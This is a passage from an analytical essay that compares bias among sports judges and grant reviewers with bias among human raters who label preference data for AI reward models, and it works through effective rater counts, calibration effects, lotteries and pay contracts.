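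Ranking judges by how closely they match the panel could also reward conformity. The system's designers seem to know this. They plan to add expert feedback because a judge who disagrees with the panel is sometimes right, according to notes on their presentation that cocteautwin (2026) posted in *ISU Congress 2026*, a skating forum discussion. According to the same notes, about 15 to 20 of the 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed significant bias towards their own country. Testing 51 unbiased judges at the usual 5% threshold would flag two or three by chance.

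Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* describes stricter limits on the grades for elements, which take effect in the same season as the rankings. But the ISU will apply the rankings to the World Championships first, so other events can serve as a comparison. If the premium falls more at the World Championships than at an event such as the European Championships, the new grading limits can't be the whole reason. One championship a year is a small sample, so a clear answer may take several seasons.

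Skating could also let competitors challenge their marks. A challenge works best when officials can check the mark against a video, as with the number of turns in a jump. It would help less with marks such as composition, where favouritism is largest. Developers face the same limit if they let a second rater dispute a label. A third person can settle whether an answer contains a false date, but can only add another opinion on whether it is too chatty.

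### Limits on one person's influence

A federation can have only one judge on a panel, so no country supplies more than a ninth of a full panel's marks. Preference data often has no such limit. In the earlier pool of 40 raters, five people each supplied 12% of the labels, and the effective number of raters was 13. If the developer capped everyone at 5% and divided the remaining work equally among the other 35, the sum of squared shares would be 5 × 0.05² + 0.75²/35 = 0.0286. The effective number of raters would rise to 35, and the typical tilt would fall from 0.138 to 0.085.

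The 35 raters would have to label almost twice as much as before. A developer who has already collected the data could instead give less weight in training to labels from the raters who labeled the most. This wastes some labels, but a large dataset has enough without them.

Capping each rater's share of the labels does not limit the influence of people who affect every label. In skating, a technical controller supervises the officials who identify each jump and set its value before the judges' grades count. Liu and Shen found that skaters scored about 0.37% higher when the controller was a compatriot. The increase in a compatriot judge's own mark was five times as large, but that mark is only one of nine, so it adds roughly 0.2% to the final score. A compatriot controller therefore raises the final score nearly twice as much as a compatriot judge does, though the controller estimate is imprecise,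 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.7%. The nearest equivalent in preference labelling is the person who writes the raters' instructions. If OpenAI's instruction to reward humility made all its contractors favour hedging, spreading the work more evenly among them would not have helped.

The ISU already keeps the leading skaters' federations off the technical panel, and Liu and Shen recommend the same rule for judges. Developers can easily apply it to AI judges by having a model from another family compare GPT and Claude answers. For human raters, a sensible version would be to have someone other than the prompt's author choose between the answers. The drawback is that the author may know best what the prompt meant.

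### Discussion in grant panels

Funders often try to reduce disagreement by having reviewers meet and talk. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested this by having four panels of experienced NIH reviewers discuss and score the same set of applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

For example, suppose three reviewers' scores for an application vary independently around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average score has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. If they then talk until everyone adopts the average, their disagreement disappears, but the panel's score is no more accurate than before. If everyone instead adopts the most persuasive member's score, the panel's score has a standard deviation of 1, because it reflects one person's opinion. Two panels would then differ from each other more than they did before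 discussion, although the members of each would agree perfectly.

Larger studies have found similar results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (2015) cites research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among reviewers but didn't make the final score more reliable. The paper itself examined a European Union scheme in which three experts usually assessed each proposal, and they agreed closely even before they met. It suggests this may be partly because most of the proposals were strong. Gymnastics judges also agree most about excellent routines.

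According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (2020), some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. As with Johnson's correction, the effect is larger than it sounds, because a funder that supports one proposal in five would replace between a quarter and a third of its funded list.

Funders sometimes change the reviewers at the same time as the rules. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (2018) describes a national funder that brought in patients and other stakeholders as reviewers. Only 13 of the 25 best-scoring proposals after the second phase of review had been in the top 25 after the first. The evaluation credited the new reviewers with influencing the decisions. But it had no comparison group of scientists who scored the proposals again, and noisy scores would have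 produced some of the turnover anyway.

Developers hold similar meetings when they calibrate raters, going through disputed examples until everyone gives the same answer. This can clear up a misunderstood instruction, but it can also spread one confident person's taste to the whole pool. If it raised the correlation between raters' affinities from zero to 0.2, the effective number of raters in an equal pool of 40 would fall from 40 to 4.5, while the agreement statistics improved. A developer can test for this by calibrating two groups separately and having both label the same new pairs. If agreement rises within the groups but not between them, the raters have learned each other's habits.

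### Drawing lots near the funding line

Other funders besides the Swiss National Science Foundation have drawn lots among proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection in its Explorer scheme since 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have since tried the method.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand funder, found that 63% thought random selection acceptable for Explorer grants, but only 40% for other kinds of grant. Finding out whether lotteries lead to better research is harder than finding out whether applicants accept them. Comparing applicants who won the lottery with those who lost measures the effect of the funding, not whether reviewers would have chosen better projects. To test that, a funder would have to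 assign some rounds to a lottery and others to ordinary ranking.

A simple calculation suggests that a lottery reduces quality only slightly when proposals are close. Suppose two proposals differ in true quality by 0.2 points, and three reviewers score each with a standard deviation of 1. The better proposal gets the higher average 60% of the time, compared with a 50% chance of winning a lottery. The lottery therefore lowers the winner's expected quality by only 0.02 points. If the reviewers also share a bias of 0.4 points towards famous universities, and only the weaker proposal comes from one, the better proposal wins on scores just 40% of the time, so the lottery is the better method.

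But reviewers' scores decide which proposals enter the lottery, so the same bias can still keep out a good application from a little-known university by pushing it below the lower cutoff.

In preference labelling, the equivalent is to record a tie when raters are almost evenly split. The developer trains the reward model to give both answers the same score instead of letting one vote decide. This reduces noise but doesn't remove the pool's bias. If raters like length, they split evenly when the longer answer is slightly worse and its length makes up the difference. Recording these pairs as ties teaches the reward model that extra length makes up for slightly lower quality.

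### Paying raters for quality

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a company should check and pay raters when no correct answer exists. In their model, a rater reads a share η of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The usual check compares the rater's choices with an expert's. Their alternative, self-consistency, checks raters against their own choices.

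Suppose a share p of the population prefers the first of two answers, and the expert and the rater are both drawn from that population. If the expert is always careful, and a careful rater always repeats a choice, the two checks give

chance of matching the expert = 1/2 + 2η·(p − 1/2)²

chance of repeating the earlier choice = 1/2 + η²/2

When 70% of people prefer one answer, a perfectly careful rater matches the expert only 58% of the time, and one who tosses a coin matches 50% of the time. It takes about 420 items checked against the expert's answers to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way. A careful rater would make the same choice whenever an item was repeated, so five repeated items would expose most coin-tossers. Even if careful raters repeated only 80% of their choices, about 25 repeated items would be enough.

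Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of using the results to set pay. A bonus contract pays extra to raters whose measured quality passes a threshold. A linear contract raises pay steadily with measured quality. Because the company measures quality imperfectly, it does worse than it would if it could see each rater's effort, and the shortfall shrinks as it checks more items (n):

bonus contract: proportional to 1/√(I·n·log n)

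linear contract: proportional to 1/(I·n)

where I is how much one checked item reveals about the rater. If these rates held for small samples, going from 20 checked items to 80 would cut the shortfall to a quarter under a linear contract, but only to about two fifths under a bonus. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues (2023) had favoured bonuses. It assumed that people choose among a few fixed levels of effort, while Liu and colleagues let effort vary continuously. Which contract is better therefore depends on whether raters decide to be careful or careless, or slow down and speed up by degrees.

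The researchers present these mathematical results alongside real preference data. No published trial appears to have compared reward models trained on preferences from raters paid under different contracts.

Paying raters for self-consistency would also pay them to adopt simple quirks. Someone who always picks the longer answer, for example, will repeat every choice while reading very little. Swapping the order of the answers would catch a rater who always picks the left one, but not this rater. The reward model would learn such quirks easily because the choices are so consistent. A developer could guard against this by including pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

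Asking other people to judge a rater's work replaces the rater's quirks with the judges' own. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, ran a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, partly to learn whether organizers could reward good reviewing. They padded some reviews with uninformative text, then asked one group to judge the padded versions and another to judge the originals. The padded versions got higher quality scores. A bonus based on such scores would have paid reviewers for writing longer reviews, even if the extra text was uninformative.

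How good judges and raters are rewarded also matters. Ambitious ski jumping judges hope to be chosen for the Olympics, where each will still be one of five judges. Labelling companies can reward good raters with more work, but this increases those raters' share of the labels and lowers the effective number of raters. Paying them more per label, without giving them more labels, would avoid this.

### Most raters have no favourite

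A skating judge often has a stake in who wins, as may her federation, while a rater comparing two anonymous answers usually has nothing to gain from either. Rules against vote trading, or against marking down a compatriot's rivals, therefore address a problem that most preference data doesn't have. Liu and colleagues assume that raters go wrong by saving effort. They contrast this with work by Hao and Duan (2024), in which raters deliberately misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests. Hao and Duan's account fits skating better, and also fits public votes on Arena, where a company's staff or fans might recognize its model.

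Sanctions may also work less well on sincere preferences than on strategic marking. A judge knows who her compatriots are and can decide not to favour them, but a rater may not know that he prefers bulleted answers, so a general warning about bias wouldn't help him correct for that preference. We can't tell from the fall in skating judges' premium for compatriots whether reviews reduced only strategic marking or also made judges restrain an honest liking for familiar skaters.

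A developer could run a small experiment to test whether raters become less biased when they are told which bias is being checked. It would tell half of them that it was checking for a preference for longer answers, tell the other half only to be careful, and have everyone label the same pairs. If the first group chose longer answers less often, the developer would still need to look at pairs in which the longer answer was clearly better, because some raters might have started picking the shorter one every time.
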